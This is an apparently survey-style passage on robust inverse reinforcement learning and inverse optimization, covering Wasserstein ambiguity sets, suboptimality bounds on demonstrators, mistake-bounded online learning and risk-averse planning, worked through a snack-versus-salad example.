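Feature-matching games treat the recorded averages as nearly exact, but records contain errors, and short ones can be unrepresentative. An observer can allow for this with an ambiguity set that contains every data distribution close to the observed one. A different kind of set allows for mistakes by the demonstrator. The observer assumes a limit on how suboptimal the demonstrator's choices were and keeps every reward function under which those choices fall within the limit. The observer must also choose the size of each set, and that choice can determine the conclusion.

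### A ball around the data

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that observations would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In symbols,

W(Q, P) = min E‖z − z′‖

where z follows Q, z′ follows P, and the minimum runs over all ways of pairing them up. A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ε, where P̂ is the observed data with equal weight on each observation. Small errors count for less than large ones, so recording a speed of 50 as 51 moves the distribution much less than recording it as 90.

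In the snack example, suppose the distance between a snack and a salad is 1. Going from seven snacks in ten meals to six changes one meal in ten, so the distance is 0.1. A ball of radius 0.1 around the data therefore contains every snack rate from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Robust inverse optimization

Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, use such a ball to infer what someone wants from repeated decisions. Each time, the person sees a signal s, such as a list of prices, and picks an option x. If R is a candidate reward function, its suboptimality loss is

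loss(R; s, x) = max over y of R(s, y) − R(s, x)

This is how much the person gave up, according to R, by picking x instead of the best available option. The paper also defines a bounded rationality loss, max(loss − δ, 0), for people who settle for anything within δ of the best. The observer then solves

min over R of max over Q in the ball of E_Q[loss(R; s, x)]

In the snack example, the person loses 0.3 per meal on average if d = +1 and 0.7 if d = −1. With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case losses are 0.4 and 0.8. The ball raises both by the same amount, so the observer still concludes that the person prefers the snack.

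When the person's own imprecision is the only problem with the data, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suggest estimating δ as the smallest value for which every observed choice is within δ of optimal. Here that value is 1 for both preferences because the person picked each food at least once, so this method can't distinguish between them.

The main guarantee concerns future decisions. Let ε₀ be a limit on how far measurement noise can move the distribution, and let ε_N(β) be an allowance for having only N observations. If the distribution has no very heavy tails and

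ε ≥ ε₀ + ε_N(β)

then, with probability at least 1 − β, the ball contains the distribution of the person's noise-free behavior. The expected loss on new decisions is then no larger than the worst-case loss that the observer calculated. With a large enough radius, the observer in the snack example could promise that the person will lose at most 0.4 per meal, as judged by d = +1.

That promise would also hold for a tempted person who prefers salad, since it covers only how well the reward function accounts for behavior.

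The allowance ε_N(β) also shrinks slowly. If the signal and the choice together have k > 2 dimensions, it falls in proportion to N^(−1/k) once N is large, so halving it at k = 20 takes about a million times as much data.

### Which versions a computer can solve

How hard the problem is to solve depends on the form of the reward function. The worst-case problem becomes a convex program if the reward is a weighted sum of the parts of the decision, the weights don't depend on the signal, and the constraints are convex. Without prior information about the weights, the observer solves two such programs for each part of the decision and keeps the best answer.

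If the reward is quadratic, or a weighted sum whose weights depend on the signal, even calculating the worst-case loss of a single candidate from one observation is NP-hard. For quadratic rewards, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give a convex program that never understates the worst case. A test can show that its answer is exact, and in their experiments the answer often passed when the radius wasn't too large.

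Minimizing the distance between predicted and actual decisions would be more natural, but it is NP-hard even without a ball. An existing method that does this found no feasible solution when given more than ten observations in problems with ten signal variables and ten decision variables.

The paper tests the weighted-sum version on simulated people whose choices fell short of the best by up to a fixed amount, in a random direction. The observer had ten observations, and the results are averages over 100 random problems. Compared with the same method at a radius of zero, the ball reduced the loss on new decisions at all 25 problem sizes, from 0.14 to 0.12 in the smallest problems and from 0.62 to 0.54 in the largest. Predictions of the decisions improved less, and in the largest problems there was no difference.

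When Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues treated the same imperfections as bounded rationality, their method again had the lowest loss, but its predictions were usually slightly worse than the older method's. In another test, the person's true reward function contained square roots, while every candidate was quadratic. A positive radius gave the best results there too, so the ball can help when the true reward function is not among the candidates. But none of these simulated people made mistakes in a consistent direction.

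Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, extend the approach to people who balance several goals, such as a portfolio manager who weighs risk against profit. Because the observer doesn't know how much weight the person gives each goal, the loss is the distance from the observed decision to the nearest Pareto-efficient one, meaning a decision where doing better on one goal would require doing worse on another. This loss isn't convex, but their algorithm gets within any chosen tolerance of the best answer in finitely many steps.

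### Several agents at once

A group's behavior can be harder to interpret because the observer has to infer what each member wants from what they do together. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, study a network of radars that share a limited budget of, for example, transmission power. They assume that the radars coordinate, meaning their signals maximize a weighted sum of their individual utilities within that budget.

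With perfect measurements, the observer can test this assumption by checking whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, and any solution gives a utility function for each radar. With noisy measurements there may be no solution, so a simple approach is to relax the inequalities by the smallest amount that makes them solvable. The robust approach chooses the utilities that need the least relaxation in the worst case over a Wasserstein ball. The algorithm repeatedly searches for the possible dataset that most violates the current answer, adds it to a list, and solves the problem again for the whole list.

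Snow and Krishnamurthy ran 100 simulations with three radars and five rounds of signals. The robust approach cut the worst-case error in the reconstructed utilities from 0.90 to 0.46, while the average error rose slightly, from 0.063 to 0.069. The theoretical limit on the number of repetitions grows as (1/δ + 1)^(2TM + 2) for M agents, T rounds and a tolerance of δ. It is about 10³³ for these simulations, but the algorithm needed fewer than ten repetitions on average.

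*Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) generalizes this to other groups, such as drones tracked by radar. The observer first uses a statistical test to decide whether noisy measurements are consistent with coordination, then estimates the utilities robustly. The test checks only whether some set of utilities fits the measurements, so a group could still pass if every member had the same constant bias toward one option, and the estimated utilities would include that bias.

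### Bounds on how badly someone chooses

To allow for mistakes by the person, an observer can work with the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that is compatible with the demonstrations. Poiani, Curti and colleagues, in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the observer sees one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some trainees. For each weaker demonstrator i, the observer knows a number ξᵢ and keeps only the reward functions that satisfy

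V*(s) − Vᵢ(s) ≤ ξᵢ for every state s

Here V*(s) is the optimal demonstrator's expected total discounted reward from state s onward, and Vᵢ(s) is the weaker demonstrator's.

The weaker demonstrators are informative because they take actions that the optimal one avoids. Suppose there are two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, and the optimal demonstrator takes the first. This shows only that the second action is no better. If a trainee always takes the second action and loses at most 0.5, the rewards differ by at most 0.5, which rules out a quarter of the remaining possibilities. A bound of 0.1 would rule out 81% of them. If the trainee took the second action only one time in ten, the same bound on loss would give a limit on the difference that is ten times looser.

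Sometimes the observer can calculate ξ from what makes the demonstrator weaker. For someone who has the same reward function as the optimal demonstrator but discounts the future with γ′ instead of γ, Poiani and colleagues prove that this value is always large enough:

ξ = 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a person can lose at most 10 in total. The formula bounds the loss at 1.8 for γ′ = 0.89, but at 10 for γ′ = 0.8, which rules out nothing. A similar formula covers false beliefs about the environment. At γ = 0.9, it becomes uninformative once those beliefs put about 3% of the next state's probability on the wrong states. Both formulas are loose because they have to hold for every possible reward function.

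A smaller feasible set can also take more data to estimate. The observer has to learn the weaker demonstrators' policies accurately, which can require a very large number of samples if those demonstrators take some actions only rarely.

### Without an optimal demonstrator

An observer of ordinary people seldom has an optimal demonstrator to start from. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove this requirement. Each demonstrator k has an occupancy measure ρₖ, scaled to add up to one, and a declared bound ξₖ. The feasible set contains every reward function R with

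max over ρ of R·ρ − R·ρₖ ≤ ξₖ for every demonstrator k

R·ρ is the average reward of a policy with occupancy measure ρ. The observer keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every person's bound. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be nonnegative and sum to one. The observer can search the resulting set with linear programming.

In the snack example, it is simpler to fix the scale by requiring d to be +1 or −1. The person's loss is again 0.3 or 0.7 per meal, so the declared bound determines the answer:

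| Declared bound ξ | Preferences that remain |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | None |
| From 0.3 to just under 0.7 | Only the snack |
| 0.7 or more | Both |

If the person is a tempted salad lover, their true loss is 0.7, so a bound of at least 0.7 leaves their preference undetermined. A bound slightly below 0.7 gives the wrong answer, and nothing in the result indicates the error.

Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close the set gets to the reward functions that make the truly optimal policy best. Both results assume that the declared bounds are correct and put an upper limit on the gap, which is the most that the optimal policy could lose under any reward function still in the set.

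The first result is useful when someone, or some mixture of the demonstrators, behaves almost optimally:

gap ≤ ‖ρ − ρ*‖₁ + ξ

Here ρ* is the optimal occupancy measure, and ρ and ξ belong to the demonstrator or mixture that makes the right side smallest. If a demonstrator differs from the optimal policy in 2% of what they do, the first term is 0.04. For the tempted person, who eats snacks at 70% of meals when the best rate is zero, it is 1.4. The gap can't exceed 1 on this scale anyway, so the result doesn't limit it any further for this person.

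The second result requires that, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator (not necessarily a near-optimal one) has a nearly exact bound and falls further behind the optimal policy under that reward function than under a right one. That demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward function then exceeds the bound.

Suppose three people all do best by eating salad at breakfast, lunch and dinner, and the better food at each meal is worth 1 more. The first eats a snack at breakfast, the second at lunch and the third at dinner, so each loses 1 per day. The observer knows that nobody loses more than this. Either food could be better at each meal, which gives eight possible combinations of preferences. If snacks were better at breakfast only, the second person would have chosen wrongly at breakfast and lunch and lost 2, which exceeds the limit. The other six wrong combinations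 also put at least one person over the limit, so only the true combination remains, even though all three people make a mistake every day.

The example depends on the three demonstrators making different mistakes. If all three ate salad until dinner and then gave in to a snack, each would still lose 1 per day. But a reward function that favors snacks at dinner would make all their choices perfect, and no upper limit on their losses could rule it out. More generally, a correct upper bound cannot exclude a reward function under which every demonstrator loses less than under the true one. Treating a shared temptation as a preference usually produces such a reward function.

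### Experiments with incomplete knowledge

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move a traveler to another square. In one test, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the others. The table shows how much the optimal policy lost under the inferred reward function, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, first demonstrator only | Feasible set, all 20 | Maximum entropy IRL, first only | Maximum entropy IRL, all 20 |
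| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL gained almost nothing when each demonstrator knew a different portal, because it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do most often. Each portal went unused by 19 of the 20 demonstrators.

A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each simulated demonstrator knew one tool and made incorrect calls to the others. The trained model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

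Both experiments fit the second guarantee because the demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge. Neither experiment included a bias that pushed all the demonstrators toward the same wrong choice.

The feasible set also contains useless reward functions, such as one that values everything equally, which makes any behavior optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward function in the set under which the demonstrators most outperform a weak baseline policy. In the snack example, the baseline might choose at random and take the snack half the time. The person takes it more often, so this rule selects d = +1 even when a valid bound leaves both preferences in the set.

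### Noise in the data and bias in the person

Instead of a bound on the person's losses, the observer could put a limit on the bias itself. To compare this with a ball around the data, suppose that d can be any number and the noisily rational model has β = 1. Under model A,

d = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the snack rate. If p can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, d lies between 0.41 and 1.39, and every value means that the person prefers the snack. The ball contains different snack rates, but the observer interprets all of them as if there were no temptation.

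Suppose p stays at 0.7 and the pull of temptation can be anything from 0 to b. The observer subtracts the pull from 0.85, the value of d without temptation, so d lies between 0.85 − b and 0.85. Its sign becomes uncertain once b exceeds 0.85.

| Snack rate | Pull of temptation | Range of d | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.41 to 1.39 | Prefers the snack |
| 0.7 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.85 | Prefers the snack |
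| 0.7 | 0 to 2 | −1.15 to 0.85 | Uncertain |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.09 to 1.39 | Uncertain |

The last row combines the two kinds of uncertainty. The sign of d is known under either one alone, but under both, d could be positive or negative. Choosing what to serve someone in that case is a separate problem, which belongs to cautious planning.

An observer could treat temptation as measurement noise and try to cover it with a bigger ball. Model B's temptation raises a salad lover's chance of taking a snack from 0.27 to 0.73, so ε₀ would have to be 0.46. A ball of that radius around 0.7 contains every snack rate from 0.24 to 1. It includes the salad lover, but also people who love snacks and hold back, a possibility the observer may have no reason to suspect. A range for the strength of temptation expresses the observer's suspicion more precisely, because it extends in only one direction.

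### Choosing the size of the set

The radius of a ball around the data should depend on how much data there is. If the true snack rate is 0.7, the observed rate falls within 0.1 of it about 70% of the time in ten meals and about 98% of the time in 100. A radius of 0.1 is therefore rather small for ten meals and reasonable for 100. The radius can keep shrinking as more meals are observed, but the range for temptation doesn't shrink with more meals.

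The formula behind the guarantee for robust inverse optimization is hard to use in practice, because it contains unknown constants and the radius it gives shrinks very slowly. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues choose the radius by cross-validation instead. They set aside part of the data, fit the model to the rest with radii from 0.0001 to 0.5, and pick the radius that does best on the part set aside. They repeat this with up to five different parts and average the chosen radii. This is a sensible guard against chance patterns in a small sample, but it can't reveal a bias that affects all the data equally, such as a temptation that is just as strong at the meals set aside as at the others.

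If the radius is too small, the observer fits the noise and loses the guarantee. The ball can also be empty, as happened in a test where measurement errors produced recorded choices the person could not have made, so no possible behavior was close enough to the data. The best radius was then usually the smallest one that made the ball nonempty. If the radius is too large, the observer can't tell the candidates apart. In the snack example, a radius of 0.7 admits every snack rate, and the worst-case loss is 1 whichever food the person prefers.

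Bounds on suboptimality are harder to choose, because a person's true loss depends on the reward function the observer is trying to find. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually, checking how well the result performs and whether the constraints still hold. They describe this as a heuristic and leave better methods to future work.

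The heuristic could easily go wrong for the tempted person. The true preference drops out of the set when the bound falls below 0.7, but the constraints don't fail until it falls below 0.3. Between those values, the observer sees a consistent set that contains only the wrong answer.

An observer can do better with evidence that people are making mistakes. Poiani and colleagues show that their theory also works with lower bounds on a demonstrator's loss. If the observer somehow knew that the person in the snack example loses at least 0.5 per meal, that would rule out d = +1, under which the loss is only 0.3, and leave d = −1.

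Setting a minimum for the bias has the same effect. Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment suggested a pull of 1.2 to 1.9. If that range applied to this person, d would lie between −1.05 and −0.35, and the observer could conclude that the person prefers salad. But the figures describe groups, and the range would exclude the true value for someone who isn't tempted at all.

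## Guarantees for any sequence of demonstrations

The guarantee for robust inverse optimization assumes that future decisions come from the same distribution as past ones. This assumption can easily fail, for example when an assistant changes the menus people choose from. Some other guarantees hold for every sequence of situations and choices, even one picked by an opponent who knows the method. In each round, the learner makes a prediction or a recommendation, then sees what the person did. These guarantees limit the learner's total loss over all rounds.

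### Predicting behavior

Bayesian model averaging already has a guarantee of this kind. Let a candidate k be a pair of reward function and behavior model, with prior weight w_k. The average gives the whole sequence of choices the probability

P_avg(data) = Σ w_k P_k(data)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term w_k P_k(data). Taking negative logarithms gives

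−ln P_avg(data) ≤ −ln P_k(data) + ln(1/w_k)

P_avg(data) is the product of the probabilities the average assigned to each choice just before it happened, so −ln P_avg(data) is the total log loss of a learner that updates after every choice. This loss exceeds that of the best candidate, k, by at most ln(1/w_k), however long the sequence is and even if none of the candidates is true.

In the snack example, models A and B, with two preferences each, make four candidates. With equal weights, the excess is at most ln 4, or 1.39. Over the ten meals, the best candidates have a log loss of 6.13 and the average has 6.80.

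This bound limits errors in predicting behavior, not errors about the reward function. After a million meals with the same share of snacks, the average would predict the meals almost as well as any candidate and still give about a 50% chance that the person prefers the snack. If the best predictor has the wrong reward function, as with the person who always eats with a health-conscious friend, the average can predict behavior well by matching that predictor.

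Good predictions can also lead to bad recommendations. Suppose that under one candidate model the person picks at random from ten acceptable dishes, and under another from eleven, with only pasta on both lists. The person actually accepts the eleven dishes but always orders pasta. Each order has probability 1/10 under the shorter list and 1/11 under the longer one, so 100 orders favor the shorter list by about 14,000 to 1. A learner that imitates the favored candidate recommends an unacceptable dish nine times in ten. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove that choosing the most likely candidate can fail like this no matter how much data there is.

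### Voting on what is acceptable

Serving pasta would have been safe, because both candidates accept it. Joshi and colleagues turn this idea into a method that needs no behavior model. They assume that the true reward function is on a finite list R, and that each function on the list divides the possible answers to a question into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The demonstrator always gives an acceptable answer but may choose among them in any way. The learner never finds out whether its own answer was acceptable.

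A simple learner gives the answer that most of the remaining reward functions accept, then crosses off those that reject the demonstrator's answer. It can make a mistake only when no answer suits every remaining reward function, and in that case any demonstration crosses off at least one. It therefore makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes, which is a lot when the list is long.

Joshi and colleagues do much better by using weights. Every reward function starts with a weight of 1, and each round has three steps:

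1. The learner gives the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight.
2. After seeing the demonstration, it sets the weight of every reward function that rejects the demonstrated answer to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every remaining reward function that rejects the learner's own answer.

The total weight never increases. The doubling adds the weight of the reward functions that accept only the demonstrated answer, while the deletion removes at least the weight of those that accept only the learner's answer. The learner's answer won the vote, so the weight removed is at least as large as the weight added. Meanwhile, the true reward function survives every deletion and doubles at every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the total, so

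2^M ≤ |R|, or M ≤ log₂|R|

With eight reward functions, the learner makes at most three mistakes. Suppose a canteen offers soup every day and a different special on each of seven days. Seven reward functions accept the soup and all the specials but one, with a different exception for each. The eighth accepts every special but not the soup. This one is true, so the person always takes the special. If ties go to the soup, the votes are as follows:

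| Day | Simple majority: soup, special | Weighted vote: soup, special |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| 2 | 6, 6 | 6, 7 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 6 |
| 7 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

Both methods wrongly serve soup on the first day. The weighted vote then doubles the weight of the eighth reward function, which is enough to choose the special every day after that. The simple majority makes seven mistakes.

With other lists, the learner can make all three mistakes. If the eight reward functions cover every combination of snack or salad at breakfast, lunch and dinner, breakfast gives no information about lunch, and an unlucky learner gets all three meals wrong.

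If the starting weights are unequal and add up to one, the same argument limits the number of mistakes to log₂(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the true reward function. This resembles the bound for Bayesian averaging, but it counts errors about what the person finds acceptable. The bound also holds for an infinite list of reward functions, provided each has positive weight. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) applies the voting method to producing valid text in an unknown language.

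The learner can choose well without identifying the reward function. If only salad is acceptable under one reward function, and both salad and a second food are acceptable under another, then observing a person who always eats salad will never rule out either function, but serving salad is acceptable under both.

### Rewards with continuous parameters

Most reward functions have adjustable parameters, so there are infinitely many of them and log₂|R| is infinite. Below, d is the number of reward parameters, not the reward difference in the snack example. Each choice has its own regret, between 0 and 1.

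One remedy is to use a grid, a finite set of reward functions. For every possible reward function, the grid contains one that assigns each choice a regret within ε of the original. Voting over the grid limits the number of rounds with regret above 2ε, but regret can still reach 2ε in each remaining round. A finer grid reduces that regret but contains more reward functions. Even with the best choice of ε, the bound on total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to d log T.

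Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, removes the dependence on T by using many grids in one vote. Grid j has precision 2^−(j+1), and its points share a starting weight of 2^−j. Each point accepts every option whose regret, according to that point, is no greater than the grid's precision. The learner then deletes and doubles weights as before. Each grid has a point close enough to the true reward function to survive every deletion, and this point doubles whenever the learner's regret exceeds 2^−j. If grid j has N_j points, then

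number of rounds with regret above 2^−j ≤ log₂ N_j + j

A grid of precision ε typically needs at most (A/ε)^d points, where A is a constant that reflects the size of the class. For d = 5 and A = 3, the regret exceeds 1/2 in at most 18 rounds, 1/4 in at most 24 and 1/8 in at most 30. Each halving of the regret allows only about six more rounds, so the total stays finite:

total regret ≤ d(log₂ A + 3) + 2

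This bound is about 25 in the example, regardless of the number of rounds. The best single grid for a million rounds has a weaker bound of about 106. In a test with 512 rounds and an adversary that searched for errors, the combined vote had an average total regret of 2.1, while two single grids had 21 and 89.

No method can improve on a bound proportional to d for every class of rewards, because if d questions each depend on a different parameter, any learner has to guess each answer once.

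The combined vote is slow, however, because the number of grid points can grow as T to a power proportional to d, which is manageable for one parameter but not for ten. The winning option also needn't be the best under any single reward function, so the learner gets a recommendation without an estimate of what the person wants.

Researchers soon solved both problems for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that keeps an estimate of the weights and recommends the best option under that estimate. If the person chooses something else, the true weights must rate that choice at least as highly as the recommendation. The learner therefore moves its estimate in the direction of the difference between the two options, taking smaller steps in directions it has already explored. The total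 regret is proportional to d, and each update takes about d² operations.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced the bound to a multiple of √d, the best possible order for these rewards, but without a practical limit on running time. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) achieved the same order in polynomial time. If the weights and the options are vectors of length at most 1, the total regret stays below 13√d, which is 130 for 100 parameters. An automated system built on the Gemini 4 model found the proof.

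For some infinite classes, every method fails. Suppose that under every reward function except one, soup is acceptable at each meal, along with either pasta or curry, in any pattern across the meals. Under the exception, pasta and curry are always acceptable and soup never is. If the person never takes soup, the learner can't tell whether soup is always right or always wrong. It could tell if it saw all the acceptable dishes at one meal. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses a class like this to show that demonstrations can be much less informative than full sets of correct answers, even when the situations come from a fixed distribution.

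### What a biased demonstrator adds to the bound

Deleting reward functions is too harsh for people who make mistakes, so Joshi and colleagues also give a softer update, with a small number γ that controls how fast the weights change:

w(r) ← w(r) × (1 + γ)^(learner's regret under r) × (1 − γ)^(demonstrator's regret under r)

For every reward function on the list, this guarantees

learner's total regret ≤ (1 + 2γ) × demonstrator's total regret + log₂|R| / γ

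Dewasurendra proves a similar result for continuous parameters. The learner's total regret is at most (1 + η) times the demonstrator's, plus a term that depends on d and η but not on the number of rounds. The observer can make η as small as they like, but a smaller η makes the second term larger.

These bounds are useful only if the demonstrator's total regret grows slowly. In the snack example, let the list contain "prefers the snack" and "prefers the salad", and suppose the wrong food costs 1 per meal. With γ = 0.1, the bounds for 1,000 meals are:

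| Person who prefers salad | Person's expected regret | Bound on the learner's expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never takes the snack | 0 | 10 |
| Takes the snack by mistake at meal t with probability 1/t | 7.5 | 19 |
| Noisily rational (model A) | 269 | 333 |
| Tempted (model B) | 731 | 887 |

Mistakes that become rare do little harm. After a million meals, the bound for the person in the second row is only 27. The tempted person, however, keeps losing about 0.73 per meal, so the bound for that person grows in proportion to the number of meals. That bound is also worse than chance, since a learner tossing a coin at each meal would lose only 500.

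Besides being loose, the bound has the problem that it applies to both preferences at once, so the learner can't serve many more snacks or salads than the person eats. For the tempted person, the learner's long-run share of snacks must be between 68% and 88%, and a smaller γ brings it closer to the person's own 73%. The result is therefore much the same as with feature matching.

The example of the noisily rational person shows the disadvantage of having no behavior model. An observer who knew that this person's mistakes were random would soon work out that they prefer salad and serve nothing else. The voting method has no basis for treating the rarer choice as a mistake, so it keeps serving some snacks.

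A learner can still do better than the bound suggests. Dewasurendra tested the softer vote on ten users of the MovieLens rating site, using a model fitted to each user's ratings as the true reward function. In each of 256 rounds, the demonstration was the movie the user had rated highest out of ten, which wasn't always the best according to the model. The learner's total regret averaged 3.5, compared with 14.8 for the demonstrations, probably because the differences between the ratings and the model didn't consistently favor one kind of movie.

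For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Cai and colleagues measure mistakes by C, the total amount by which the person's choices are worse than the learner's recommendations. Their bound is proportional to d + C, and they show that some dependence on C is unavoidable. Their learner needs an upper limit on C in advance, while Gupta and colleagues get a bound of √d + C without one. Both bounds compare the learner with what the person actually chose, even when that choice was a mistake. If a salad lover gives in to temptation and takes a snack, a learner that also serves a snack incurs no loss for that meal, even though salad would have been better.

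A constant bias can even look like perfect behavior. Suppose a person always picks the option with the highest value of r + b, where r is the true reward and b is the pull of temptation. If r + b is also on the list, the person has no regret under it, so the guarantee means the learner must also choose well under r + b. The learner then gives in to the temptation almost as reliably as the person does.

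## Choosing actions when the reward is still uncertain

Hedged inference often leaves several reward functions plausible, and someone may have to act before learning which is right. In the snack example, averaging over models A and B with an 80% prior on A left a 79.0% probability that the person prefers the snack (d = +1) and a 21.0% probability that they prefer the salad (d = −1). Suppose a buyer has to stock the person's kitchen. Per meal, a kitchen with only snacks is worth d and one with only salads is worth −d. A kitchen with both is worth 0.3 under either preference, because the preferred food is always there but the person doesn't always eat it.

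### Planning for the average reward

The simplest approach is to maximize expected reward. Let u be a policy's occupancy measure, so that its total discounted reward under a reward function R is R·u. If reward function Rᵢ has posterior probability pᵢ, the expected total is

Σ pᵢ (Rᵢ·u) = (Σ pᵢ Rᵢ)·u

The right side is the policy's return under a single reward function, the posterior average. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that maximizing expected reward is therefore the same as planning for the average, so the spread around the average has no effect on the plan.

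In the snack example, d averages 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58, so the buyer stocks only snacks. They would do the same if they knew d was exactly 0.58, but then the purchase couldn't be a mistake. Here it has a 21% chance of being the worst of the three options.

Planning for the average can still lead to a cautious choice. With equal priors on A and B, the probability of "prefers the snack" is 50.4%, the average of d is 0.008, and the buyer stocks both foods. The equation also assumes that the buyer learns nothing more before acting. If they could ask the person and get a reliable answer, they would earn 1 per meal instead of 0.58. Asking is therefore worth up to 0.42 per meal, which a buyer who kept only the average couldn't calculate.

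### A common scale and baseline

Averaging reward functions makes sense only if they use the same units, and behavior doesn't determine the units. Suppose that d can be any number and the person takes the snack at 70% of meals. Model A with β = 1 gives d = 0.85. Model B, written as P(snack) = σ(βd + 2) with β = 1, gives d = −1.15. With equal weights, the average is −0.15, which favors salad. With β = 2, model B gives d = −0.58 and the average becomes 0.14, which favors the snack. Yet both versions of model B allow the same behavior, because doubling β only halves the d needed to produce it.

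The main example avoids this problem by fixing d at +1 or −1 under both models. This assumes that a tempted person cares about food exactly as much as an untempted one, which no record of meals could confirm.

Researchers usually fix the scale with a rule about the feature weights. Without such a rule, multiplying the weights by a constant could make a policy's loss as large or as small as you like without changing which policy is best. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) makes the absolute values of the weights add up to one. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) makes their squares add up to one instead. If someone cares equally about two features, each weight is 0.5 under the first rule and 0.71 under the second, so this reward function counts for more in an average under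 the second rule. I know of no argument that settles which rule is right.

A cautious planner also needs a common baseline. Suppose the observer adds 2 to every payoff under d = −1. This wouldn't change anyone's behavior or which option has the highest average, since all three averages rise by 0.42. But a kitchen with only snacks would now be worth 1 under either preference, while one with both foods would be worth 0.3 in the worst case. A buyer who plans for the worst case would therefore switch from both foods to only snacks because of an arbitrary constant.

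Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, but a worst-case planner tends to choose whatever serves as the reference. If the buyer compares every option with a kitchen that has only snacks, keeping that kitchen is worth 0 for certain, while stocking both foods might gain 1.3 or lose 0.7. The buyer therefore keeps only snacks. If the reference is a kitchen with only salads, the buyer keeps only salads for the same reason.

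One candidate for the reference is what would happen without the agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prefer this baseline to the best possible outcome, because an agent can fall short of that and still do good, and to the worst possible outcome, because that is what a capable, malicious agent would bring about. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot without causing a catastrophe, so they add a second reference value, this one for a course of events unrelated to what people want. They measure how catastrophic an outcome is by how far it falls from the first value toward the second. This is a sensible way to define harm, but a worst-case planner could still get stuck at the baseline. For example, if a tempted person who shops alone buys only snacks, such a planner would keep buying only snacks.

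### Worst cases, regret and tails

A worst-case planner looks for the policy with the highest value under its least favorable reward function:

max over u of minᵢ Rᵢ·u

Minimax regret compares the policy with the best one under the same reward function:

min over u of maxᵢ [max over u′ of Rᵢ·u′ − Rᵢ·u]

Adding a constant to every payoff under Rᵢ doesn't change the regret, so this rule doesn't need a baseline, but it still needs a common scale.

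Neither rule uses the posterior probabilities, but two measures from finance do. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the highest value that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the policy's average value in the worst fraction 1 − α of cases, which for α = 0.9 means the worst 10% of the posterior.

| Kitchen | Value if d = +1 | Value if d = −1 | Average at 79.0% | CVaR at α = 0.9 | Largest regret |
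| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only snacks | 1 | −1 | 0.58 | −1 | 2 |
| Only salads | −1 | 1 | −0.58 | −1 | 2 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The average favors snacks, while CVaR, the worst case and minimax regret all favor both.

VaR can miss serious risks. At α = 0.75, a kitchen with only snacks has a VaR of 1, because the person prefers the snack with 79% probability. The other 21% doesn't affect VaR, however bad that outcome would be. CVaR counts that 21%, and its value at the same level is −0.68. VaR is also harder to optimize. Brown and colleagues note that finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, while optimizing CVaR is a convex problem.

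An observer who has no posterior and only a range for the bias can still use worst-case planning or minimax regret. If the pull of temptation is between 0 and b, a snack rate of 70% puts d between 0.85 − b and 0.85. A kitchen with only snacks is then worth 0.85 − b in the worst case, so worst-case planning favors stocking both foods once b exceeds 0.55. Stocking both has a regret of up to 0.55, since d might be 0.85. The maximum regret of stocking only snacks exceeds this once b is above 1.10, and minimax regret then favors both foods too. When b is between 0.55 and 1.10, only the worst-case planner hedges, even though both planners choose among the same three kitchens.

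### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted posteriors
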